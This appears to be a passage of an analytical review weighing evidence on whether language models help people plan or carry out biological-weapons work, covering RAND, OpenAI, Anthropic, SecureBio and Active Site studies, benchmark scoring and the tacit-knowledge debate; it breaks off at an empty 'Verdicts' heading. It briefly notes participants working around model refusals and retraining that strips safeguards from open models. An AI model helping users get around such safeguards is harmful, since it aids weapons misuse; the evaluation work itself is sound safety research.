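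Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Participants worked alone in a session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively, and saved neither group any time.

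GPT-4 appeared to help experts more than students, but this may be because the two groups used different versions and the students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals. OpenAI also found that the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, which made them a poor stand-in for the untrained people in the 2023 warnings. It declined to draw strong conclusions from their scores.

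OpenAI said the study showed "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The second claim caused an argument. When researchers make many comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance. With 50 independent comparisons and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups, so if OpenAI counted all 50 combinations, the threshold for each difference fell from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

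Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics publicly questioned whether the correction was appropriate, since the results would have been significant without it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy.

The Bonferroni correction makes sense if all the measures mattered equally, but it was far too strict if total accuracy was the main question. OpenAI doesn't name a main measure in its account of the method, but its headline finding is about accuracy, which favors the critics. The purpose of the test also favors them, because the correction reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" to give early notice of danger, and it observed that missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm.

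The argument does not change the size of the effect, which was 0.88 points for the biologists with or without the correction. It also does not make that figure a ceiling, although the words "at most" imply that it is one. If the footnote refers to the biologists, and their gain only just passed the ordinary test, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

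Walsh also objected to the scoring. A participant who missed an early step lost credit for everything that depended on it, so someone who got the rest right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This is realistic in one way, because a failed step can end a real attempt. But it hides partial knowledge, which a person with more than five hours might have completed.

### Reassurances that went further than the tests

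When the interim report came out, RAND told its newsletter readers that LLMs could produce outputs that might assist in planning an attack. In January 2024 it told them, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The final report makes a weaker claim. Mouton and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the models they tested "did not measurably change the operational risk", and in the conclusion that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

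Readers also simplified the result. The title of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum began *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, which was more than RAND had shown. The person who posted it had shared earlier warnings and rightly thought it important to publicize the negative result too. Walsh thought both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their findings, because RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only access to information.

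The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology gave its own reassurance the same month, concluding that LLMs at that time "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon" (quoted by Peppin and colleagues). Its reason was that they provided no new information beyond what was on the internet. RAND's review of its teams' chats supports that reason, and OpenAI found more dangerous material online than it had expected. But the reason is not enough to support the conclusion, because a tool can make people more capable without telling them anything new, as Gopal and colleagues had already argued. The trials support the conclusion better. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit on its main measure even from the much stronger models of mid-2025, which makes a large benefit from the models of 2023 unlikely.

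Peppin and colleagues reached a similar view at the end of 2024, after reviewing four studies of chatbots and attack planning. Three of the studies, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, compared chatbots with the internet. Anthropic, which tested its model Claude 3, reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern, and that researchers should examine the whole path to an attack. Several members of the team worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop LLMs. Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that Gryphon Scientific had taken part in all three comparisons. It supplied two of RAND's eight judges, and it wrote the tasks and graded the answers for OpenAI. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected testers would be.

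None of this evidence settles the claims about later models. Mouton and colleagues called it an open question whether planning an attack lay just beyond the models of 2023 or would always be too complex for an LLM. RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion from RAND's January 2024 newsletter. Both conclusions can be true, because they concern models about two years apart.

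The warnings about future models are hard to disprove. Soice and colleagues gave no date and did not say who would decide that a pathogen had been "credibly identified". Gopal and colleagues wrote that "sufficiently capable" models would help attackers unless developers safeguarded them properly, but did not say how capable was sufficient. If a model turns out not to help, they can reply that it was not capable enough. Later researchers have asked narrower questions that a trial can answer. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examines how much newer models help novices with biology on a computer.

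### Verdicts

OpenAI is not a biosecurity organization, but its claim qualifies for scoring because Gryphon designed the tasks and Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande was a co-author.

| Claim about the models of 2023 | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues: chatbots can guide untrained students through identifying and acquiring known pathogens | Held up in part | Low. The chatbots gave relevant information, but nobody tried to acquire anything or measured the gain over the internet. |
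| Gopal and colleagues: models have not yet crossed the danger threshold | Held up | Low. None of the 17 participants got enough information, but the threshold also depends on benefits that nobody measured. |
| Mouton and colleagues: planning an attack is beyond the chatbots of summer 2023 | Held up | Moderate. No plan was satisfactory, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain large enough to make the average plan so. This covers only models with safeguards. |
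| RAND's newsletter: existing models are "not capable of helping" | Cannot be tested | High. A study this small cannot distinguish no help from a little. |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The measured gain was small, but OpenAI did not define "mild" and had too few participants to set a low ceiling. |
| The US biotechnology commission: LLMs do not significantly raise the risk | Held up | Moderate. Several indirect tests agree that there was no large effect, though none covers the whole path to a weapon. |

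| Claim about later models | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues: LLMs will make pandemic agents widely accessible once someone credibly identifies them | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The claim has no deadline and no agreed test of its condition. |
| Gopal and colleagues: releasing the weights of more capable models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The claim gives neither a date nor a level of capability. The part about removing safeguards was already true of Llama 2. |

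## Benchmarks and planning trials of 2025 and 2026

The warnings of 2023 were mainly about models that did not exist yet. By 2025 developers had released much stronger models, and researchers could test them without a laboratory by using benchmarks or planning trials. In a planning trial, people write out how they would obtain or make a dangerous agent, and experts grade the result. Both methods measure only work done on a screen, so neither shows whether anyone could carry out a plan.

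### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, measures troubleshooting skill. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, SecureBio wanted the questions to cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work, and they left out explicitly hazardous material.

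Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own specialties and allowed them 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any source except LLMs and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent, and the best model at the time scored 43.8 percent.

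News reports and policy papers usually quote a different figure, that the model "outperformed 94% of expert virologists". This means the model scored higher than about 94% of individual virologists in their own areas of expertise, but it still got more than half the questions wrong.

The all-or-nothing scoring also makes a moderate difference in knowledge look like a large one. Suppose every question had five statements, and a person judged each one independently. Someone who was right about 74 percent of the statements would answer 22 percent of the questions correctly (0.74⁵), and someone who was right about 85 percent would answer 44 percent correctly (0.85⁵). An 11-point advantage on single statements would therefore double the score. The model beat the virologists, but its score doesn't show that it knew twice as much.

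The VCT lost most of its value as a warning sign within weeks. Anthropic had set its threshold for the test at the virologists' average score. In May 2025 it published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model and its tests, and called the VCT saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed that average. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that most public biology benchmarks had saturated but the VCT had not. The two differ only in how they use the word. Epoch AI meant that models were close to a perfect score, and on the VCT they were not. TakeOverBench lists 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025.

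Models that anyone can download have since outscored experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own, on the 107 text-only questions in a revised VCT. The best model scored 56.4 percent, while experts scored 21.1 percent on the same questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark about pathogens that could be used as weapons, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for experts. The top five were within about one point of each other, so an official can learn almost nothing from the result about which of these models deserves the most concern.

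RAND looked at a wider range of tests in *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) and also found that leading models scored near or above expert level. The high scores are therefore not limited to SecureBio's questions, but they don't measure how much of the model's knowledge reaches the person using it.

### Novices with and without AI

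SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, studied that question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026. They recruited 57 people and used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, did the coding tasks, each either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had an hour and a half for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

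The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is actually an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so it was closer to three and a half times as high. The calculation goes like this:

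- 5 percent accuracy is 5 right answers for every 95 wrong, or odds of 0.053
- 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219
- odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18 percent

The ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 12 and 27 percent. If the novices had started at 50 percent, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81 percent, which is only 1.6 times as high.

The gain was large on either measure. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with AI, while experts averaged 22.2 percent. On the pathogen test, novices scored 10.4 percent with the internet and 41.3 percent with AI, while experts scored 31.0 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The exception was a test of molecular biology techniques, on which experts scored 32.5 percent and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent.

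The comparison with experts favored the novices. They could spend 90 minutes on a question for which the experts had at most 30, and the experts had no AI. The results support the claim that a novice with AI can match an unaided specialist on written questions of this kind, but the study did not measure how much better a specialist with AI would do.

On most of the tests, the best models scored higher alone than when novices used them. The best model scored 49.2 percent on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who had AI. On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills, the best model scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI scored 42.2 percent. Novices with AI scored higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but a few participants had found some of its questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

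Participants struggled partly because they could not tell good answers from bad ones. Most of those with AI tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. When they said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time. An attacker would have no answer key and would face the same difficulty. A model's score when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can get from it today, though the gap between the two could shrink as people get used to working with AI.

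AI made no measurable difference on one long virology task. The group without it scored 58.2 percent and the group with it scored 53.4 percent. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this meant participants didn't need AI to find the right source. This is plausible, and it would mean that some of the uplift elsewhere came from better searching. But only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

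The headline figure warrants caution for two more reasons. Going by the study's table of assignments, the ten people without technical training supplied about 390 of some 450 answers, so the figure depends heavily on how those ten happened to work. SecureBio also wrote several of the benchmarks, which share a style of question that suits LLMs.

The study's claim about safeguards is less well supported than its claim about uplift. The abstract says that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. These participants gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, which is not the same as reporting little difficulty. The software that sorted the comments also found AI refusals in the notes of 22 percent of the participants working without AI, which suggests that the sorting was rough. Many of the questions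 were harmless enough that there was little reason for a model to refuse them.

### Anthropic's planning trials

A planning trial comes closer to what an attacker would do, because participants must put together a whole plan. Few developers have published one. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with such a trial. It evidently did not count OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

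To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft individual plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon Scientific's assets the year before, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent. Every plan contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the attempt fail.

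Anthropic ran a harder trial for Claude Opus 4.5, in which biologists with doctorate-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte designed the task and the scoring. Anthropic's description does not include the number of participants. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists with the same level of expertise. Those with AI scored 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. However, the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

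The table compares these trials. We calculated the internet-only scores for the two virus protocol trials from the multiples that Anthropic published.

| Model and task | Participants | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4, virus protocol | Not stated | 27.4% | 49.8% | 22.4 | 1.82 |
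| Claude Opus 4.5, virus protocol | Not stated | 33.9% | 66.8% | 32.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, biologists' protocols | 33 in total | 37% | 64% | 27 | 1.73 |

Mythos Preview was the newest and most capable of the three models, but it ranks lowest in the last column because its comparison group did better than the others. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study, and the table suggests that this advice applies even within one company.

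The individual multiples are also uncertain because the groups were small. Anthropic had said in advance that a multiple of 2.8 or less in the acquisition trial would keep risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's multiple was 2.53, which the company sensibly judged too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Anthropic gives a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both groups' scores. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the multiple runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, and it would be wider if they are standard errors.

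Outsiders can't check the grading because developers withhold their detailed rubrics, with good reason, since a rubric for a weapons plan would help someone write one. But scores depend on the rubric. Deloitte updated its rubric between two rounds of the acquisition trial, and under the new version the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. Without the rubric, readers can't tell whether a ten-point rise reflects better science or a more complete list of materials.

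Anthropic has since published a more qualitative judgment of Claude Sonnet 5. It considers the model to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and is uncertain how much it would speed up people who already have the expertise. Sonnet 5 is less capable than several of the company's other models, so this judgment does not cover the strongest ones.

### What Amazon and Reflection found

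A planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon during the study, confirmed a material gain from AI only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. The participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned an attack with AI from the start, a second planned without it and revised the plan with AI the next day, and a third never had AI. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. The result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because the two companies used different models, participants and standards of proof, but it does show that such trials don't always find a large gain in biological planning.

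Reflection ran a smaller trial to test whether Beam, the open model it was about to release, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open model already available. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. Nemesys Insights, a firm that had also worked on Amazon's study, developed the criteria with outside specialists.

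The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total, which accounts for most of the 16-fold difference between the groups. Reflection AI said the result was not statistically significant.

But the trial cannot support the company's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices. No participants worked with only the internet, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. Ten people per group is also too few to dismiss the one who scored 56. If one person in ten does well, the true proportion could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent.

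Refusals could also account for some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused 65 percent of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36 percent. If the participants met the same refusals, the trial partly measured how often Beam refused to help. This matters especially for an open model, because Gopal and colleagues showed in 2023 that cheap retraining can remove such refusals.

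### Multiples and fatal errors

Most of these results are reported publicly as multiples, without the starting rate. Among 1,000 people, a multiple of 2.5 could mean that the number who write a workable plan rises from 2 to 5, or from 200 to 500.

A high starting rate also limits how large the multiple can be. In its analysis of the acquisition trial, Anthropic treated an uplift of five times as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even a perfect score with a model's help would have been an uplift of only four times. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the most any model could add was 75.

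The Opus 4.5 trial shows how much a result can depend on the comparison group. Anthropic had registered in advance that a multiple above 2 would be an important signal, and the result was 1.97. An average score about one point higher would have crossed the threshold. Participants had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time helped the internet group as well. Against the internet group from the Opus 4 trial, Opus 4.5 would have reached a multiple of about 2.4. Anthropic was right to use the group that had the same amount of time, but an official who heard only that the result was "below the threshold" would not have known how close it was.

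The scores also give a poor idea of whether a plan would work. Anthropic's graders looked for 18 possible critical failures in each virus protocol, and the company says that even one would probably make the protocol useless. Protocols written with Opus 4 averaged 8.4 failures and those written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent of each other, the chance of avoiding all of them would be:

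- with Opus 4: (1 − 8.36/18)¹⁸, or about 1 in 76,000
- with Opus 4.5: (1 − 5.8/18)¹⁸, or about 1 in 1,100

By this calculation, the average score rose by a third, while a flawless protocol became about 70 times as likely but remained very unlikely. The real chances of a flawless protocol are probably higher, because someone who understands the subject will avoid many of the errors at once. The extra two days may also explain some of the improvement. Still, the example shows why a score of 67 percent doesn't mean that a plan is two-thirds of the way to producing a virus.

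A plan with a fatal error can still be dangerous. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned Claude Opus 4 separately, said its critical errors would have stopped many attackers. It remains possible that a few would notice the errors and correct them. High scores, meanwhile, can overstate the danger. To keep the rubric for Reflection's trial from being dangerous itself, Nemesys Insights left out several key elements, so a plan could meet all 14 criteria and still be incomplete.

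### Verdicts

Casagrande's forecast about the models of 2024 was the most specific of the early predictions. Anthropic found only minor uplift from Claude 3 in 2024. A year later, Claude Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans, but every plan still contained critical failures. The warning by Soice and colleagues that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible is still rated "cannot be tested", because better answers and plans do not show that anyone could obtain an agent. Like OpenAI's earlier reassurance, Reflection's qualifies for scoring because specialists in weapons threats designed the scoring.

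| Claim | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casagrande (2023): the next year's models will make few enough errors to support planning a complex scientific project, unless prevented | Held up in part | Moderate. Substantial help with planning arrived about a year late, and serious errors remained. The trials used models without safeguards, so prevention doesn't explain the errors. |
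| Gopal and colleagues (2023): future models will cross the threshold at which unrestricted access does more harm than good | Cannot be tested | Moderate. Open models now beat virologists on written tests, but nobody has compared the harm with the benefits. |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*: LLMs substantially improve novices' work on computer-based biology tasks | Held up | Moderate. The gain was large on most of the tests, and Anthropic's acquisition trial points the same way. Ten people supplied most of the answers. |
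| The same study: safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use | Cannot be tested | Moderate. The researchers counted participants who did not mention difficulty, and many questions gave models little reason to refuse. |
| Reflection AI: neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material uplift to novices | Cannot be tested | High. The trial had no internet-only group and only ten people per model. |

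## Laboratory trials and the tacit-knowledge objection

Planning trials don't include physical work, which is where critics of the warnings about AI think most of the difficulty lies. This tacit-knowledge objection is older than chatbots, and until recently both sides argued about it mainly from history. In 2025 Active Site measured how far novices got in a laboratory with and without AI.

### What the critics claim

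Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to let amateurs make biological weapons. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet program. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon, then sent samples and detailed protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years, for a total of five, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

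On her account, written protocols fall short because they leave out things their authors do without noticing and describe what worked with one laboratory's water, equipment and staff. Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who pass it on by working side by side. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. Secret programs are poorly suited to building this knowledge because they usually start with little expertise and their precautions against discovery hinder learning.

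Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) give a biological reason for the same conclusion. Living organisms evolve and react to handling, so working with them takes a long period of trial and error, and learning to handle a pathogen is harder than obtaining one. They also argue that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were simple, but this argument is weaker because few have tried. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, are more moderate. They think discussions of weapons programs often neglect tacit knowledge, but that information technology has eroded parts of it.

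Other critics stress manual skill. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, which draws on interviews with scientists, reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting, the routine transfer of small amounts of liquid, right. It also cites Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerated. The reader wrote that, in their experience, most of this work requires only basic coordination and first-year college science, and called Aum freakishly incompetent.

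These writers make at least three separate claims. The first is that written instructions can't convey hands-on skill. The second is that novices know too little to tell good advice from bad. The third is that the hardest part is keeping a group's skills together through every stage of a project. Video lessons or laboratory robots could weaken the first claim, and more accurate models could weaken the second, but none of these would do much to weaken the third.

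### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In their June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but carried out the complex chemistry needed to make explosives in 2011. They also review attempts to write down how to construct a pathogen. From such cases they derive a list of "elements of success", including acquiring materials and performing procedures, that a language model can describe in words.

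Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged the models' guidance accurate. In the final version, which RAND published in December 2025, they conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can master difficult laboratory work alone. But one success is weak evidence of how often people succeed, because those who fail quietly leave no record. The case also comes from chemistry, where, as Olvera notes, a trace of contamination usually does no harm, while a stray microbe in a biological culture multiplies. Brent and McKelvey knew enough to judge whether the models' answers in the dialogues were accurate, but their test leaves open whether someone without that knowledge could act on them.

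Ouagrham-Gormley answers such arguments by saying that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down with enough care. No list, she argues, can include what people do without realizing it or what only a whole team knows. She adds that even perfect instructions would not give a reader the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions.

Her definition is probably closer to how laboratories work, but it makes the objection hard to test, because whenever a novice succeeded at a task, a critic could reply that it had needed little tacit knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing beforehand a task that people agree requires a teacher. Cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, is a fair candidate because students traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. It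 was one of the tasks in Active Site's trial.

### What novices managed at the bench

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

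Participants worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, and could try each task as often as they liked. The organizers gave them goals without protocols, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The first task was a warm-up in pipetting. The next three, the core tasks, were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring RNA. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

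| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference on the main measure was well within chance (P = 0.759). We calculated its 95 percent confidence interval as about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the AI of mid-2025 would let an extra tenth of such novices complete the sequence, which is the gain Righetti assumed for his AI coach. But it can't rule out a doubling from this low starting rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting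 a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Cell culture showed the strongest sign of a benefit. Among all participants, the 13.5-point gap narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. An ordinary two-sided test would give roughly P = 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner (P = 0.02). Hong and colleagues treat this as a real improvement, and it may well be, but after several comparisons it could also be due to chance.

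Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in one analysis. They estimate that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These are the best single figures available for novice uplift at the bench, and they suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none. The benefit could be larger on longer projects, where gains could compound. For example, three independent gains of 1.42 multiply to about 2.9. The gains did not compound this way in the trial, since the AI group did slightly worse at cloning.

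AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can put their group ahead at every step of a task.

The internet-only group's results are harder for the critics to explain. More than half of its members kept human cells alive over several generations with no mentor and no AI, a much higher share than Hong and colleagues say they had expected. Five people completed the whole core sequence. Long apprenticeship is evidently not necessary for laboratory work at this level. However, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique helped where reading about it did not. The critics can fairly reply that a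 video partly substitutes for a mentor, and that these tasks were easier than weapons work. The organizers supplied the laboratory and simplified the cloning, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### Errors that practice would not have fixed

The models did badly at the part of cloning that people can do on a computer, which is choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. They often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. The models' mistakes were in explicit knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, AI should have helped most with this computer-based work.

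*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the AI group's chats and notebooks. Many participants had requested extra pieces along with the right ones, then used the wrong ones. The original coding implied that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly, and since only 12 of them succeeded, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But in their final attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not work, and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who had a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

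We can use these figures to roughly estimate what better advice would have done. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the calculation shows that when a trial records only who finished, a model's mistakes can look like a lack of manual skill.

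Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. Both organizations had previously published warnings about AI and biological weapons, so an outside check is useful. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design a complete cloning experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, passed 27 percent of the tasks that required developing a protocol. It still failed 14 of these 50 tasks when given ten attempts at each.

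The two findings are compatible, because picking the right pieces is a smaller task than designing the whole experiment. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge. The errors that ruined their designs were ones that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for but a novice would probably miss. Ten attempts also help only someone who can recognize the good one. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests how well models reason about laboratory procedures and modify them, provides similar but less rigorous evidence. An informal review of failed answers found that models did comparatively worse where a task called for an expert's intuition about the best approach.

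Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, participants using AI came to see it as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a substantial benefit.

### Smaller studies of bench work

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller pilot with about ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. They tried to make bacteria produce a harmless peptide, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The pilot was too small to give a useful estimate of uplift, and its main value was showing how to run such a study.

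OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning protocol. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), the model proposed changes, human scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model used those results to propose further changes. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the protocol became 79 times as efficient.

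The figure of 79 compares one protocol with another, not scientists who had AI with scientists who didn't, so it doesn't measure uplift and isn't comparable to Active Site's 1.42. The scientists also supplied all the manual skill. But the study is relevant to one part of the tacit-knowledge objection. Ouagrham-Gormley says that protocols have to be adapted to local conditions through experiment, and GPT-5 helped with a task of that general kind by suggesting changes after each result. AI may help people who can already do the work and accurately report what happened more than it helps beginners.

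Nobody seems to have published a controlled bench trial comparing trained biologists with and without AI. In a post for METR, one of the researchers who ran Active Site's trial called for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. He warned that they would be harder than novice trials, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define than success with an established procedure. Active Site's novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposed running novice trials like this about every six months, but none using models from 2026 appears to have been published.

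Automation could change the argument about manual skill. Even the most skeptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, she says, specialists have to calibrate automated systems for each new procedure. Active Site's participants did everything by hand, so its results do not apply to a person who could send the work to robots or to a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers.

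This work barely tests the claim about organizations, since every participant in Active Site's trial worked alone on separate tasks. The evidence for that claim is still historical. The Soviet cases are good evidence that factories struggled to reproduce a weapon designed elsewhere, but weaker evidence about a group of five people who do not need to produce as much as a factory. They also ended decades before people could get help from a chatbot.

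### Verdicts

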